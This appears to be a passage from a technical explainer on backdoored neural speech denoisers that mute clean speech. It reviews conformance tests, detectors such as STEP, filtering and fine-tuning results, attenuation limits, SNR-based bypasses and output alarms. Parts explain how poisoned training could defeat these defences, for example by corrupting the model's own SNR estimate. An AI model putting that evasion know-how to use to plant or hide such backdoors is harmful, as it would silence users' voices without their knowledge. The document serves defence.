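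Speech this clean would very probably trigger a backdoor in the phone's denoiser. The test measures how strongly the phone transmits each frequency and compares the result with set limits, so a phone that sent silence would fail by a wide margin. Headsets go through a similar test. The backdoor would go undetected only if the manufacturer turned noise suppression off for the test, or if something about the played recording kept it from triggering the backdoor.

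A separate 3GPP test measures how well the phone transmits speech in background noise. The tester plays 16 sentences in noise, and *Send speech quality and noise intrusiveness in the presence of ambient noise* specifies the clean speech as the undisturbed reference. 3GPP's *Sending performance in the presence of ambient noise* requires average scores of at least 3.7 for speech quality and 2.7 for the background noise. A backdoored denoiser could pass this test for the same reason it does well on VoiceBank-DEMAND. Some requirements for noise suppression in mobile phones also include a listening test to confirm that clean speech is not degraded.

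The quiet-room test is good protection for a denoiser built into a phone, but it doesn't cover one that runs on a server or in a meeting app the user installs later. It also doesn't cover a new model that arrives in a software update, unless the manufacturer repeats the test. The makers of these products have to include clean speech in their own tests.

### Backdoor detectors for speech models

Security researchers have also developed programs that check a speech model's input for triggers while the model is running. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses only the model's final label, such as a speaker's name or a spoken command, and needs no access to the model's parameters or training data.

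STEP makes 26 altered versions of each recording and measures how often the label changes. In 15 of these versions, it mixes in speech from another recording. This should often change the label of an ordinary recording, while a strong trigger tends to keep the label fixed. The other 11 versions alter the sound but not the words, for example by adding noise or echo or changing the speed. An ordinary recording should keep its label under these changes, but a fragile trigger may stop working. STEP learns how often labels change for ordinary recordings and flags recordings that deviate.

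Wang and colleagues tested STEP against seven backdoors in a model that recognises speakers. On average, STEP rated a recording with a trigger as more suspicious than one without in 97.92% of random comparisons. For the backdoor that responds to the echo of a particular room, the figure was 95.67%, compared with 76.23% for an older method called STRIP. They also played triggers through a loudspeaker and recorded them with three phones. STEP detected every recording on which the attack had worked.

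STEP's error rate would still be a problem in a busy service. With the alarm set to produce equal rates of false alarms and missed triggers, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 4.54% for each. If 10 of 1,000 daily calls contained a trigger, STEP would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 45 false alarms.

STEP doesn't apply to denoisers as it stands, because it is defined only for speech models with discrete outputs, such as labels or words. A denoiser outputs a waveform, which changes whenever the input does, so there is no label to compare. Wang and colleagues tested STEP only on recognising commands, identifying speakers and verifying a speaker's identity, and left speech transcription to future work.

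A developer could label each output "silent" or "not silent". A clean-speech backdoor would then probably show both patterns that STEP looks for. Mixing in a second clean voice would leave the output silent, while adding noise would bring the voice back. But this test would be needlessly complicated, because a single run in which speech goes in and silence comes out already reveals the fault.

STEP also needs reference recordings without a trigger, and a defender would naturally choose clean speech. With Ouroboros, those recordings would all contain the trigger, so the detector would learn to treat the backdoor's behaviour as normal.

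Other defences rely on separating the trigger from the speech. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, first look for recordings whose label stays the same when noise or speech is added, then apply a mask to remove the trigger. They reason that triggers usually occupy different frequencies from speech. This makes sense for an ultrasonic tone or a bird call, but a mask can't separate the trigger from the speech when the speech itself is the trigger.

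*Towards Robust Speech Models* describes a defence in which a denoiser removes the trigger from the audio and the developer then prunes and fine-tunes the speech recogniser. In most tests, this reduced the attack's success rate to below 1.5%. However, the method assumes that the denoiser is trustworthy. If the denoiser had a clean-speech backdoor, adding it to protect the recogniser would create a new way to silence users.

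### Filters and fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues tested four filters that process the audio before it reaches the backdoored CMGAN. Besides the low-pass and Wiener filters already mentioned, they used a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of nearby values, and a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle one of those nearby.

| Filter | Success rate on clean speech | PESQ on noisy speech |
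|---|---|---|
| None | 99.39% | 2.714 |
| Low-pass | 99.88% | 2.304 |
| Gaussian | 71.24% | 2.446 |
| Median | 67.96% | 2.476 |
| Wiener | 44.42% | 2.608 |

The Wiener filter was the best by both measures, but it still left many users exposed. All four filters also lowered the quality of noisy speech, and would do so even if the denoiser had no backdoor. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such filters can't secure a denoiser, and the figures support that conclusion for these four.

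Adding noise might work better than filtering. MP-SENet evidently lets most speech with an SNR of 17.5 dB through. If the software added enough faint noise to bring clean speech down to that SNR, the trigger would disappear and the denoiser could then remove the noise. This should help against a fixed phrase as well as silence. It would reduce quality somewhat in quiet rooms, and nobody seems to have tested it against Ouroboros.

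#### Why fine-tuning failed

Zhou and colleagues also trained two of the backdoored models further on what they call "20% clean data".

| Model | Data set | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMGAN | VoiceBank-DEMAND | 99.39% | 84.70% |
| CMGAN | WSJ0-CHiME3 | 100% | 100% |
| SEMamba | VoiceBank-DEMAND | 99.27% | 98.18% |
| SEMamba | WSJ0-CHiME3 | 100% | 99.85% |

Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor is deeply embedded in the model's core functionality. A simpler explanation is that the new data contained no examples that conflicted with the backdoor. In backdoor research, "clean data" usually means data that nobody has tampered with, which for a denoiser would be ordinary pairs of noisy inputs and clean targets. They don't describe the data further, and they never mention pairs in which clean speech is both the input and the target.

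If the fine-tuning used ordinary pairs from VoiceBank-DEMAND, every input had an SNR of 15 dB or less. The model already handled such speech correctly, so the loss put little pressure on the model to change how it processed clean speech. The results therefore show that ordinary fine-tuning is inadequate, but not that the backdoor is hard to remove.

Fine-tuning on pairs of the form (yᵢ, yᵢ), with clean speech as both input and target, is the direct remedy because it penalises the model for muting clean speech. As with the speaker-activated backdoor, fine-tuning should work best when the new data include the trigger.

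The same pairs can also protect a model during its original training. Suppose a developer unknowingly trains on P poisoned pairs but adds H pairs with clean speech on both sides. By the earlier calculation for a squared-error loss, the best possible model multiplies clean speech by

H / (H + P)

With 1,157 poisoned pairs, adding 129 of the new pairs would limit the loss to about 20 dB, and adding 1,157 would limit it to 6 dB. Real networks follow this formula only roughly, but it suggests that a modest number of clean examples could turn complete silence into a faint voice. Removing the poisoned pairs is still clearly better.

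Pruning needs similar care. The usual method removes neurons that stay inactive on inputs without a trigger. Here those inputs would have to be noisy, because noise-free speech would activate the neurons that the backdoor uses, and the defender would keep them. Zhou and colleagues report no pruning results.

### A limit on how much the denoiser can remove

If a backdoored model does reach users, the software around it can still prevent complete silence. One way is to limit how far the denoiser may turn down the sound. The program can do this by mixing a faint copy of the input into the output:

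output = (1 − a) · f(x) + a · x, where a = 10^(−limit/20)

For a limit of 20 dB, a is 0.1. If the model outputs silence, so that f(x) is zero, the listener still receives the original voice at a tenth of its amplitude. Speech that enters at −26 dBFS leaves at −46 dBFS, which is faint but audible, and the listener can turn up the volume. To keep this speech above −60 dBFS, the limit must be less than 34 dB.

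The disadvantage of a 20 dB limit is that some noise always remains. Noise at −36 dBFS would come out at about −56 dBFS or louder, even if the model removed all of it. Vendors that promise complete silence between words therefore have a reason to set a higher limit or none. The limit also does little against a fixed phrase, which would play at full volume with the real voice 20 dB below it.

Several programs document such a limit, but those that use DeepFilterNet tend to leave it too high to help. PyPI's *DeepFilterNet-rs* describes a package for running the denoiser in real time whose default limit is 100 dB, which means no explicit limit. AetherSDR's *Set DeepFilterNet3 Attenuation Limit for Strong or Weak Signals* describes the same default in a radio program. Easy Effects' *Deep Noise Remover*, an audio app's manual, recommends 70 to 80 dB. Spinorama's *Denoiser*, by contrast, documents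 a default floor of −20 dB in a traditional filter.

| Program | Type of denoiser | Limit | Lowest output for speech at −26 dBFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFilterNet-rs | Neural | None by default | Silence |
| AetherSDR | Neural | 100 dB by default | Silence |
| Easy Effects | Neural | 70 to 80 dB recommended | −96 to −106 dBFS |
| Spinorama | Traditional | 20 dB by default | −46 dBFS |

In the table, only the traditional filter has a default that would keep the voice audible, and that filter can't have this kind of backdoor. Spinorama presents the floor as a way to limit artefacts, the unnatural sounds that heavy noise reduction can cause. iZotope's *Dialogue De-noise Plug-in* describes a similar control that sets the maximum reduction in each frequency band. These limits are meant to protect sound quality, but a neural denoiser could also use them for security.

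### Leaving clean speech alone

The software could skip the denoiser when speech is already clean. This would be a good defence because the model would be off in the conditions that trigger the backdoor, but it requires a reliable estimate of how clean the input is.

DeepFilterNet already produces one. For every 10 milliseconds of sound, it estimates the local SNR on a scale from −15 to 35 dB. Schröter and colleagues use the estimate to decide which parts of the model to run:

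| Estimated SNR | What the published version does |
|---|---|
| Below −10 dB | Outputs silence |
| −10 to 20 dB | Runs both stages |
| Above 20 dB | Runs only the first stage |

The last row is only a partial bypass, because the first stage still multiplies the sound in 32 frequency bands. Multipliers of zero would silence a voice even without the second stage. The rule is meant to avoid unnecessary work on speech with little noise.

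The real-time version has a separate upper threshold for each stage. In the package described on PyPI, both thresholds are 35 dB by default. The estimate can reach 35 dB but not exceed it, so the default settings effectively leave both stages on for even the cleanest speech.

A user can lower the thresholds. Easy Effects recommends 20 to 30 dB for the first stage and 20 dB for the second, and explains that it leaves signals above these thresholds unprocessed. If both were set to 20 dB, an accurate SNR estimate would let clean speech bypass the denoiser. But the manual describes the thresholds as signal levels rather than SNRs, so a user might not realise what they do.

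The bypass also has to start at a lower SNR than the backdoor. If the model mutes speech above 20 dB and the bypass starts at 30 dB, speech between those levels is still muted. But a lower threshold lets more noise through. In *Noise Cancellation in C++ and Rust*, Muratore (2026) built a program around DeepFilterNet3 and found SNR estimates of 20 to 35 dB during speech, despite audible fan noise in the room. A bypass at 20 dB would have left nearly all of that speech unprocessed. This was one developer's informal test, using their own code to prepare the audio for the model.

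#### The estimate comes from the same model

A more serious weakness is that the SNR estimate comes from the denoiser itself. aufklarer lists it as one of the network's three outputs, alongside the multipliers for the first stage and the filter values for the second. Someone who tampers with the network may change all three.

The poisoned pairs could do this without any extra effort by the attacker. If the training program calculates the correct SNR from each pair, clean speech with a silent target looks like pure noise, so the network would learn to estimate −15 dB for it instead of 35 dB. The bypass would then stay off, and the rule that outputs silence below −10 dB, which is meant to suppress background noise, would mute the voice even if the multipliers were normal. Muratore added a similar rule, which outputs silence when the estimate has been below 3 dB for 750 milliseconds.

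A safe bypass needs an estimate of the noise level that is separate from the denoiser. XMOS's *Voice to Noise Ratio Estimator* describes a component that rates the strength of the voice relative to the noise from 0 to 1 every 15 milliseconds. It works directly from the input audio, so poisoned denoiser training data wouldn't affect it. The rating is already 0.5 at −5 dB, so a developer would have to check that it can still distinguish 20 dB from 30 dB.

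### An alarm when speech goes in and silence comes out

The software can also compare the denoiser's input and output without estimating the SNR. If a voice activity detector running on the input detects speech but the output stays below −60 dBFS for about a second, something is wrong. The comparison must allow for the denoiser's delay, which is 40 milliseconds in DeepFilterNet.

When the alarm goes off, the software can send the original audio instead. If a clean-speech backdoor triggered the alarm, the user loses almost nothing by going without noise removal, because there is hardly any noise to remove. The user would miss about a second of speech rather than a whole call. The method also works when an untampered denoiser mutes someone by mistake, so developers have a reason to add it even if they consider an attack unlikely.

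A feature that isolates the user's voice is meant to silence a television or a colleague at the next desk, so the alarm would have to distinguish the user's voice from others. Otherwise it would switch the denoiser off just when the user wanted it. False alarms should be much rarer with ordinary noise suppression, which is supposed to keep all speech.

Some software already displays part of the information such an alarm would use. Muratore's program shows the input level, the output level and the amount of suppression side by side. iZotope describes a meter that shows how much sound the plug-in is removing at each frequency. Both displays help someone who is watching them, but people on a call usually aren't.

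An alarm based on level wouldn't detect a fixed phrase in the output. The software could instead calculate the correlation between input and output, which should be close to 1 when clean speech passes through a predictive denoiser and would be close to 0 if the output were a different sentence. Generative denoisers may rebuild the waveform even when the words stay the same, so comparing transcripts would be more reliable for them, though slower.

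The alarm could also report each event to the product's maker. It would need to send only the two levels and the time, not the audio. If ten in 1,000 calls failed every day, the maker could see the pattern without waiting for complaints. This would help most when the denoiser processes only a transcription tool's copy of a meeting.
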